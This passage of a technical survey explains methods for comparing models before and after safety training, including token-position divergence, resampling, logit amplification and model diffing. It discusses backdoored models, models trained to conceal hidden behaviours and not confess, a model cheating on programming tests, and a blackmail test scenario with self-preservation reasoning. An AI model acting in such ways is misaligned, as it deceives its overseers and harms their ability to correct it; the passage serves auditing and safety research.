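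*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why training acts mainly on the opening. People who write example refusals put the refusal first. Training methods often penalise a model for moving far from its original distributions, which discourages changes later in the response. Early tokens also influence everything after them, so changing a few of them has a large effect. Qi and colleagues add that if a model always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning, training has little chance to correct what it would write after a harmful opening.

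Their divergence curve was measured on harmful answers that the chat models would rarely write. It shows that training changed little about how such an answer continues once it has begun, but it does not measure the later parts of refusals. Both studies also compare chat models with models that had never learned to hold a conversation, so some of the divergence at the first token probably comes from learning to answer at all rather than from safety training.

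The choice of text can change which tokens look important. *SafeSteer* (2026) selects "safety tokens" by comparing two models' log-probabilities on sampled replies. When the original model wrote the replies, the method selected mostly line breaks and other formatting. When it used only the first token of each reply, it selected only refusal words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately".

### Reinforcement learning changes fewer tokens

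Some training methods change a model's predictions at more positions in a reply than others. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On the tuned models' own replies, divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions under one training recipe and at more than 83% under a less restrictive one. Divergence was highest at the start of a reply, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, changed many more positions throughout the reply.

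*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the ranking test from 2023 on models trained for reasoning. The base model ranked first 78.9% of the tokens chosen by models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and 95.1% of those chosen by models trained with reinforcement learning. If the other tokens were spread evenly, greedy replies from the base and trained models would first differ after about 4 matching tokens for supervised fine-tuning and 19 for reinforcement learning.

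These results are about mathematics, and safety training may behave differently. But they suggest that fine-tuning does not always produce the few-token pattern of 2023 and 2024.

### Safety training in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so its first token is no longer the start of a refusal. In deliberative alignment, developers train the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026) trained small models on such reasoning from larger ones. These models resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, from which the researchers infer that the training is deeper. The models still failed on some prompts, but on many of those, more than half of a model's eight sampled replies were safe.

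Pathmanathan and Huang also averaged the KL divergence between the trained and original models over each reply. It was lower for unsafe replies, which they interpret as a sign that the unsafe behaviour survives from the original model. Safe replies may also contain more of the phrases that training introduced, which would raise their divergence whether or not the unsafe behaviour came from the original model. The average was an unreliable guide to safety. Using it to choose among eight replies reduced successful attacks by 17% to 32% after supervised training, but increased them on two of three benchmarks after further reinforcement learning. They explain that only some tokens affect a reply's safety, so an average over all of them is noisy.

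Two papers from late 2026 measured divergence position by position. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its safety training, which rewards safe reasoning, kept divergence from the base model high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts. On general prompts, the divergence stayed low. This clearly differs from the shallow pattern, although it does not show that every changed token contributes to safety.

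*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and make a decision before replying. Divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Both versions differed sharply from the base model at the first token, because the base model starts answering immediately. An evaluator who compared the aligned version only with the base model could have mistaken the new reply format for an effect of safety training.

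Safety training can also work without the stock refusal at the start of a reply. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed the refusal statement from the example replies. The resulting models were about as safe on jailbreak-style tests as models trained on the full replies, and they responded better to harmless requests that look harmful.

Averages by token position can mislead even when the models are well matched. The average at token 300 includes only replies at least that long, and refusals are often short, so the curve can change just because refusals make up a smaller share of the replies at later positions. The token at which a reasoning model decides whether to refuse also varies between replies, which blurs the peak in the average. Numbering tokens relative to the decision avoids this.

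A model may still register danger internally late in a reply, even if the divergence there is small. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal safety signal became clearer further into a reply, though the model did not necessarily act on it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), the internal signal for refusal dropped abruptly at the end of the reasoning in poorly aligned models, but little or not at all in better-aligned ones.

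### Swapping a token and resampling

A large divergence may have no effect on the outcome, for example if training replaced "can't" with "cannot". To find changes that affect the outcome, the evaluator has to replace a token and see how the reply ends.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed such a test for a single model. They start from one reply and go through it token by token. At each position t, they insert every reasonably probable token w in turn, let the model write many continuations, and record the final answers. Write o(t, w) for the resulting distribution of answers. The overall distribution at position t is then

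$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o(t,w)$$

A sudden change in this distribution from one position to the next marks a token that redirected the reply. The researchers accept a change only if, under their statistical model, the odds that the reply contains one are at least nine to one. On one question about an actress, the distribution for GPT-3.5 favoured the correct name until token 34, where it became concentrated on a wrong one. Some of the decisive tokens were punctuation marks or spaces.

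A model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for this test. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that methods based on uncertainty often pick out trivial choices, such as between "company" and "company's".

To compare two versions, the evaluator can insert the tuned model's token into the base model's reply and let the base model continue. Jacob and Santiago did this with Gemma 2 2B during a two-week research project. On an inappropriate request to translate a phrase, the chat model's refusal used the word "you" where the base model gave 99% probability to a quotation mark. The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark and 71% of the time when it continued from "you". The word clearly affected the outcome but did not determine it, since the base model still translated the phrase in most continuations. With 100 continuations of each kind,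 a gap of this size would be about four standard errors.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, resampled whole sentences, a method that goes back to *Thought Anchors* (2025). They cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model finish it ten times, and scored how far the answers complied. For each of two models, they chose 32 prompts where the answer depended strongly on the reasoning. In a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. One opening could lead to refusal in all 15 continuations, while another with nearly the same meaning led to compliance in almost all of its own. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, the outcome became settled more gradually.

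The two models differ in far more than their safety training, so the contrast can't be attributed to that training. Running the same experiment on one model before and after safety training would show whether the training moves the decision.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found two problems with replacing text. First, sentences the model was unlikely to write, such as handwritten ones, had smaller and less stable effects on its decisions than replacements sampled from the model. A refusal word that is very unlikely under the base model could have a similarly weak and unstable effect. Second, the model may restore whatever the evaluator removed. If a swap removes the refusal at token 5 and the model refuses at token 30 instead, the swap appears to have no effect, even though the refusal at token 5 would have been enough.

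Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the removed idea no longer returns. In a test where models could resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared easily and had almost no influence on the decision, so text that looks like the reason for a decision may have little effect on it.

### Dividing the effect among positions

A series of handovers divides the full change in the refusal rate among positions. Let H_t be the refusal rate when the tuned model writes the first t tokens and the base model writes the rest. H_0 is the base model's own rate, and when t reaches the maximum reply length T, H_T is the tuned model's rate. Hence

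$$H_T - H_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (H_t - H_{t-1})$$

and each term is the effect of letting the tuned model write one more token. Take the three-token example again, with these chances that the rest of the reply is a refusal:

| First token | Base probability | Tuned probability | Refusal if base model continues | Refusal if tuned model continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5% | 25% |
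| "I" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 95% | 99% |
| "Here" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |

The base model refuses 32.5% of the time and the tuned model 86.7%. If the tuned model writes only the first token and the base model continues, the rate is 77.5%, so the first token accounts for 45 points of the increase and later tokens for about 9. If the base model writes the first token and the tuned model continues, the rate is 49.7%, and the later changes seem to account for 17 points. They have a larger effect in this order because the base model opens with "Sure" more often. Evaluators should therefore test both orders and report both results.

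For a given text, changing the distribution at one token position can't move the refusal rate by more than the total variation distance there, because refusal rates lie between 0 and 1. If the distance is 0.01, the rate can move by at most one percentage point. The evaluator can use the logits to rule out most positions before resampling anything, although many small effects may still add up.

Shared noise reduces the number of replies the evaluator has to generate. Handing over one token later changes the reply only if the two models pick different tokens at that position, because otherwise the base model continues the same text on the same noise. If the models disagree at six positions along the tuned model's reply, the series contains only seven different replies. The base and tuned models have already written two of them, so the evaluator needs five more. If the grade changes from compliance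 to refusal just once along the series, the position where it changes decided the outcome on that draw. The position found for a single draw depends on the sampler, but the averages H_t do not.

*Sparse but Critical* reports a related experiment on competition mathematics. Its base model solved 8% of the AIME 2024 problems and one tuned model solved 26%. The researchers let the base model write, but sampled from the tuned model wherever the divergence between the two was above a threshold. Changing an average of 38 tokens per reply was enough to raise the base model to the tuned model's score. When they instead inserted the base model's tokens into the tuned model's replies, 29 were enough to lower the tuned model to the base model's score. For a more strongly trained model, which solved 45%, the corresponding numbers were 280 and 173.

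A result like this was inevitable, because a mixture that uses the tuned model wherever the two models differ is almost the tuned model. The experiment is informative because it shows that few tokens were needed and that accuracy changed gradually as their number grew. The effect of safety training may be less gradual, since one early token can turn a reply into a refusal.

### A complete study

No published study appears to have compared a model before and after safety training on shared noise. Ravfogel and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version came close, but it used prompts unrelated to safety. A study of safety training could proceed as follows:

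1. Collect harmful, borderline and harmless prompts, and randomly set aside half of each group for confirmation.
2. Check that each model reproduces its own replies on the same noise.
3. Generate replies from every model on many noise draws per prompt.
4. Grade the replies by meaning.
5. Calculate divergences on the base model's replies and on the tuned model's.
6. Do the handovers in both directions on a random sample of the pairs that differ.
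7. Repeat the main tests on the prompts set aside.

Borderline prompts are the most informative for refusals, because a model can switch from refusing them to answering them, or the reverse. Harmless prompts show how much training changed replies in general. The 1,946 clearly harmful and borderline prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues assembled from five public benchmarks would be a convenient starting point.

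The mixed results from deliberative alignment show that one reply per prompt is not enough. In the earlier example, where 7% of pairs became refusals and 3% changed the other way, 50 draws on one prompt would leave a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, larger than the 4-point effect. Bringing the effect to three standard errors would take about 550 draws. With 50 draws on each of 200 similar prompts, the sampling error of the average falls to 0.3 points. The study could therefore measure average effects well, but on individual prompts it could measure only large effects.

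The judge should see the prompt and the final answer but not which model wrote it. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" would count a rewording as a change in behaviour. The judge should grade safety and helpfulness separately, since a tuned model may give safe general advice where the base model gave dangerous details. Identical replies to the same prompt should share one grade.

Testing every position can produce many false positives. With 200 replies of 300 tokens, there are 60,000 positions, and at the usual 5% threshold about 3,000 would appear to affect the outcome even if none did. To reduce the number of tests, the evaluator can choose a few regions in advance, such as the first five tokens, the reasoning and the tokens around the decision. For a wider search, the evaluator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the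 largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. If the tests are independent, on average about 5% or fewer of the accepted results are false.

Chance tends to exaggerate the largest estimated effects, so the evaluator should measure the positions where they occur again on new noise. The evaluator should calculate margins of error from differences between prompts, since tokens in the same reply are not independent.

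### Controls for the training

Even a perfect comparison of two models shows only that they differ. To attribute the difference to safety data, the evaluator needs another tuned model that had the same training without those data. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give a good example of a controlled comparison in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They trained two OpenAI models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They trained one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give as much help as the safety rules allow. They then tested both on about 9,000 prompts, with four replies to each. The second model was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest.

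Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which had similar differences in safety training. They call this a less clean test because the models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Most outside researchers only have access to released models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) avoids these other differences by training its own variants under one procedure. The order of the training stages still mattered. Safety training followed by training to admit ignorance substantially reduced general ability, so a control model should go through the same stages in the same order.

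The comparison model should train on ordinary examples in place of the safety examples, so that both models train on the same amount of data. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), removing training examples at random raised the success rate of one kind of attack on a small Qwen model from 47.7% to 52.0%. Removing the examples that the paper's method had identified as harmful to safety lowered it to 37.0%. Without the random control, readers could not have known how much the rate might change from removing data of any kind.

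The replacement examples should also come from the same author as the safety examples, if possible. If a person wrote the safety examples and a model wrote the replacements, the comparison would mix the effect of the content with the effect of the writing. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on replies written either by the model itself or by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeeded 11.4% of the time after training on the model's own replies and 26.2% after training on Claude's.

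Even then, the control model may have learned some safety behaviour. Ordinary training replies can contain refusals, and a filter for obvious safety topics will miss some of them. The Alignment Forum post *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* proposes tracing a trait by comparing the fine-tuning of Gemini 3 Flash with that of Olmo 3, which may help identify the data the trait comes from. But the two pipelines differ in their base models, prompts and replies, so the comparison can't replace a control that differs only in the safety data.

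Each recipe also needs at least one more training run with a different seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. Shared noise reduces the error from sampling replies, but not the variation between training runs. Suppose two control runs refuse 12% and 15% of borderline prompts, and a safety-trained model refuses 18%. With a sampling error of 0.3 points, the gap between the control runs is ten standard errors, so those two models really do differ, even though neither was trained on the safety data. The safety-trained model is only as far from the higher control run as the control runs are from each other, so three models are not enough to tell whether the safety data increased refusals. Several runs of each recipe would show whether the safety-trained models consistently refuse more.

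The same applies to token positions. Two control runs will also disagree on shared noise, and their divergence at each position is the baseline for the safety-trained model's curve. If both curves are high at the first token, training on any data may be the cause, so only the safety-trained model's excess over the control runs is evidence about the safety data.

All the models must use the same chat template and serving software. The template itself can affect safety. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found that safety-trained reasoning models became consistently less safe when they received the same requests without the usual template. In one reinforcement-learning run, this gap widened over the first 40 steps and then narrowed, while the model refused more and more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate refusing first with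 the template and later with sensitive words. A comparison at step 40 could give a different answer from one at step 100. Repeating the study with a second template, applied to every model, would show whether the changes depend on the requests or on the template.

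## Other ways to find differences between two models

Coupled sampling can show differences only on the prompts an evaluator tries, and a rare behaviour may never come up in the samples. Researchers have developed several other ways to compare models, in a field known as model diffing. Some need only the replies, some use the logits, and others use the activations, the numbers computed inside a network as it processes text.

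### Hypotheses from replies

The simplest method is to have a third model read both sets of replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chat logs. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the replies. A program grouped similar differences, and Gemini turned each group into a hypothesis, such as that one model gives shorter answers. A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts without knowing which model each hypothesis described.

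This method works on any model that accepts prompts, including commercial models. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one hypothesis was that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's replies, up from 0.7% in the older version's.

They also tested a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. A separate model reads the replies, and the method looks for features that are active more often on one model's text. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the autoencoder's hypotheses were more literal. For example, tables were described as more frequent use of the pipe and hyphen characters.

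Neither method detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume its user was a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much opportunity to show this, and even 200 replies to each of those revealed no clear difference. Coupled replies to the same prompts would probably not have shown it either.

An agent that writes its own prompts can search more widely. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions both models for up to ten rounds. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. It did better on subtle changes, such as how far a model indents its code, than a similar agent that saw only one model. But it also missed the gender assumption, and instead reported real side effects of that training,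 such as shorter replies.

Kempf and colleagues sampled the two models independently, so some of the differences Gemini listed were due to chance. Shared noise would remove some of these. They kept a group of differences only if at least 65% of them pointed to the same model. If the two models were identical, a group of ten chance differences would still pass that test 34% of the time, although the check on new prompts should catch most of these groups. With shared noise, identical models would give identical replies, so Gemini would have no differences to list. The benefit would be smaller for long replies from models that really differ.

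Kempf and colleagues also searched for the tokens where the two Gemini versions' probabilities disagreed most, and sampled 20 short continuations from each version at those points. Most of the differences they found were in formatting, such as whether equations had single or double dollar signs around them. Many first differences between coupled replies would presumably be just as trivial, since shared noise would not make them more important.

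### Amplifying the difference

If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 replies, an evaluator needs about 10,000 replies to see it once. Sharing noise doesn't help, because each model keeps its own probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gets around this by exaggerating what training did. At each token, the sampler uses the logits

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{base}}),$$

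where α is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. If training raised a token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, amplification with α = 1 raises it to about 1 in 100. The method needs both models' logits at every step, and the models must share a tokeniser. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried it on three small models:

| Tuned model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
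|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a reinforcement-learning stage | Compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a backdoor, without its trigger word | A hateful phrase | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The right value depends on how far training moved the logits. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 for the OLMo model, which had barely changed.

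Amplified text comes from a distribution that differs from both models' distributions. In the earlier three-token example, amplification with α = 1 gives "Sure", "I" and "Here" probabilities of 0.007, 0.948 and 0.044. Training had left "Here" at 0.1, but amplification cuts its probability by more than half. Goodfire therefore recommends amplification for detecting behaviours and warns that it overstates how common they are.

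Shared noise could make amplified replies easier to interpret. If Δ is the amount by which training raised a token's logit, amplification adds αΔ to the tuned model's logit for that token. Provided that nothing is truncated, counterfactual stability then means that the pick can change from token i to token j only if Δ_j is larger than Δ_i. The first difference between the tuned and amplified replies is therefore always a change to a token whose logit training raised more. Where the tuned model has already switched away from the base model's token, amplification never switches it back. An evaluator could read the base, tuned and amplified replies side by side as steps in one direction, at least until they first differ.

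### Recovering what a model learned

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to find out what a model learned from its training documents. Its method, contrastive decoding diffing, leaves out the chat template and starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The". With so little context, the base model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, so the effect of fine-tuning is easier to see. To keep the text coherent, the sampler excludes any token whose probability under the tuned model is less than a tenth of the top token's.

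The researchers tested the method on models that had learned invented facts, such as ones about cake baking or a drug approval. A grader scored the recovered information from 1 to 5, where 4 required several exact names, numbers or details. The average score was at least 4 for 16 of 20 models.

Amplification accounted for only part of these scores. Gemma 3 1B scored 4.31 with amplification and 3.71 with the same openings but ordinary sampling from the tuned model. Qwen3-32B scored 3.49 with amplification and 1.82 without it. An evaluator could also use these near-empty openings for coupled replies, and would probably recover a good deal from a small model.

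The method also recovered a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom the model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented. She appeared in 56% of the documents about the drug approval and 48% of the text generated by the models trained on them. For cake baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated text. How often something appears in amplified text is therefore a poor guide to how often it appears in the training data.

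Some effects of training are too small to appear even in amplified text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that if the relevant tokens start with very low probabilities, the text may become incoherent before α is large enough to produce them. Their method runs both models on the same ordinary web pages, without generating text, and counts which tokens most often have the largest increases in logit. For example, a model trained on documents about cakes gives "cake" a slightly higher logit even on unrelated pages. In one test, the method found words related to about a third of the biases that researchers had implanted in a model.

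This is a fixed-prefix comparison, but it uses information that sampling would almost never reveal. If training raises the probability of "cake" from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, the logit rises by 4.6, which is easy to detect, but the change would make coupled replies differ only about once in 100,000 tokens.

### Estimating how rare a behaviour is

Safety training is supposed to make some behaviours rare, and an evaluator may need to know how rare. If training reduces a failure from 1 in 20,000 replies to 1 in 50,000, measuring that change to three standard errors would take about 300,000 pairs of replies, even with perfect coupling.

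In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) run amplification in reverse. They start from the base model and move its logits further away from the tuned model's, which makes the failure common enough to count. They then work back from these counts to estimate how often the real models fail. In their main example, training taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret strings without leaking information through timing, and a failure is a reply that uses an ordinary equality test. At 4.5 steps beyond the base model, where one step is the change from the tuned model to the base model, 124 of 1,024 replies failed.

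The tuned model is 5.5 steps from that point. If the logarithm of the failure rate changes by s per step, the tuned model's rate is

$$P_{\text{tuned}} \approx \frac{124}{1024}\; e^{-5.5\,s}$$

The evaluator can estimate s from the same replies. The token probabilities show how quickly each failed reply would become more likely with further amplification, and s is the average of these rates. If s were 1.6, the tuned model would fail about once in 55,000 replies. A 10% error in s would change that estimate by a factor of 2.4.

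The calculation assumes that s stays roughly constant back to the tuned model, but this isn't guaranteed. In tests, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Each estimate took up to about 1,000 labelled replies, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. Amplification can therefore be used to measure how often a behaviour occurs, provided that the evaluator corrects for the amplification and knows what failure to look for.

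### Tests on models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made it possible to compare methods on models whose secrets are known. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Further training, of two kinds, taught them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each of the 56 models and made ten guesses. These are its success rates with different tools:

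| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, without a chat template | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write many different inputs. Tools that used activations helped with some of the models trained on documents, but overall they did worse than the best prompting tools. Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to a correct guess. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions.

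The model that flattered Anthropic's researchers behaved normally with everyone else, so coupled replies to ordinary prompts would not have revealed its bias. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent identified the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the versions.

These tools examine one model at a time. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* adds a comparison with the base model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's, keeps only the strongest component of each difference, adds that to the base model, and asks the resulting model about its quirks. This succeeded on 85% to 98% of attempts with models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% with those trained on conversations. GPT-5 made the guesses, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

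*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding, which amplifies logit differences, matched sampling on shared noise on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding also worked without the base model, by comparing the tuned model with a reference that had a safety prompt. This is useful to outside auditors, who often don't have the base model.

### Features inside the models

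Comparing logits shows that training changed a prediction, but not what changed inside the network to cause it. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models' activations at once. For a given piece of text, each feature has a single strength shared by both models, but a separate direction in each model's activations. If a feature's direction has length zero in the base model, the feature appears to be new in the tuned model.

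Training minimises the error in reconstructing the activations plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the standard penalty as

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\,\bigl(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\bigr)$$

This penalty can make the crosscoder report differences that don't exist. Suppose both models have a feature of strength 3, with directions of length 1. The penalty for one shared feature is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, in units of λ. The penalty for two separate features, one for each model, is also 3 + 3 = 6, so the crosscoder may report that each model has a feature the other lacks. The penalty can also shrink a direction to zero in the model where the feature matters slightly less. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret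 Chat-Tuning*, found many such errors when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Using a different rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features removed most of these errors. The features that remained included several for refusing different kinds of request.

A simpler option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This closed 88% of the gap in predictions between the two models, compared with 60% for a crosscoder.

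Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures and tokenisers, where shared noise has little use. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model in advance, because an ordinary crosscoder tends to favour shared ones. In tests with known answers, this method found more of the real differences but also more false ones. They compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material that only the OpenAI model had. The model tried to write out song lyrics when they suppressed the feature, and refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when they amplified it.

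Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary of this work, reports that a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five repeat runs. It also warns that one comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which may matter for safety. An evaluator could check a feature by running the tuned model with and without it on the same noise, as in the earlier steering experiments. Any difference between the replies would then be due to the feature.

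A dictionary of features may be unnecessary if training was narrow. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the Activation Difference Lens, which compares the two models' activations on the first five tokens of unrelated text. Researchers can convert the difference into likely next words, or add it to the tuned model's activations to push its replies towards the subject of its training. In tests by Brzozowski and colleagues, the method usually identified only the general subject and averaged 2.42 out of 5. Kocher and colleagues found that it did worse when the training data also included ordinary text, and that their logit method did better than the lens at every mixture they tried. Safety training usually covers many topics alongside other data, so the lens would probably be less informative about it.

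### An order of use

An evaluator with access to both models' weights could combine the methods as follows:

1. Generate coupled replies to a wide range of prompts and have another model propose hypotheses about them. This is cheap and finds common changes, like the tables in Gemini's replies.
2. Use amplification, near-empty openings and logit differences on unrelated text to look for rare changes.
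3. Measure every suspected behaviour in the real models, with coupled replies if it is fairly common and with the method of Reichherzer and colleagues if it is very rare.
4. Use divergence by position and token swaps to find where in the reply the change happens.
5. Look for features that might explain the change, and test them by steering on shared noise.

Comparing activations comes last because it takes the most work and produces the most candidate differences, and because AuditBench's agent did better with good prompts. An outside evaluator of a commercial model can usually do only the first step, and must do it without shared noise.

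Goodfire's OLMo experiment shows how the steps fit together. After 5% of the training stage, ordinary sampling gave no sign that the model would comply with the harmful request, but the amplified model complied once in 25 replies. By the end of training, the unamplified model complied once in 100. At that rate, 1,000 coupled pairs should contain about ten where the tuned model complies. The base model refused in all 50,000 of its replies, so it would refuse in nearly all of those ten pairs, whichever coupling was used. The evaluator could then search those pairs for the token where the tuned model's reply turned toward compliance.
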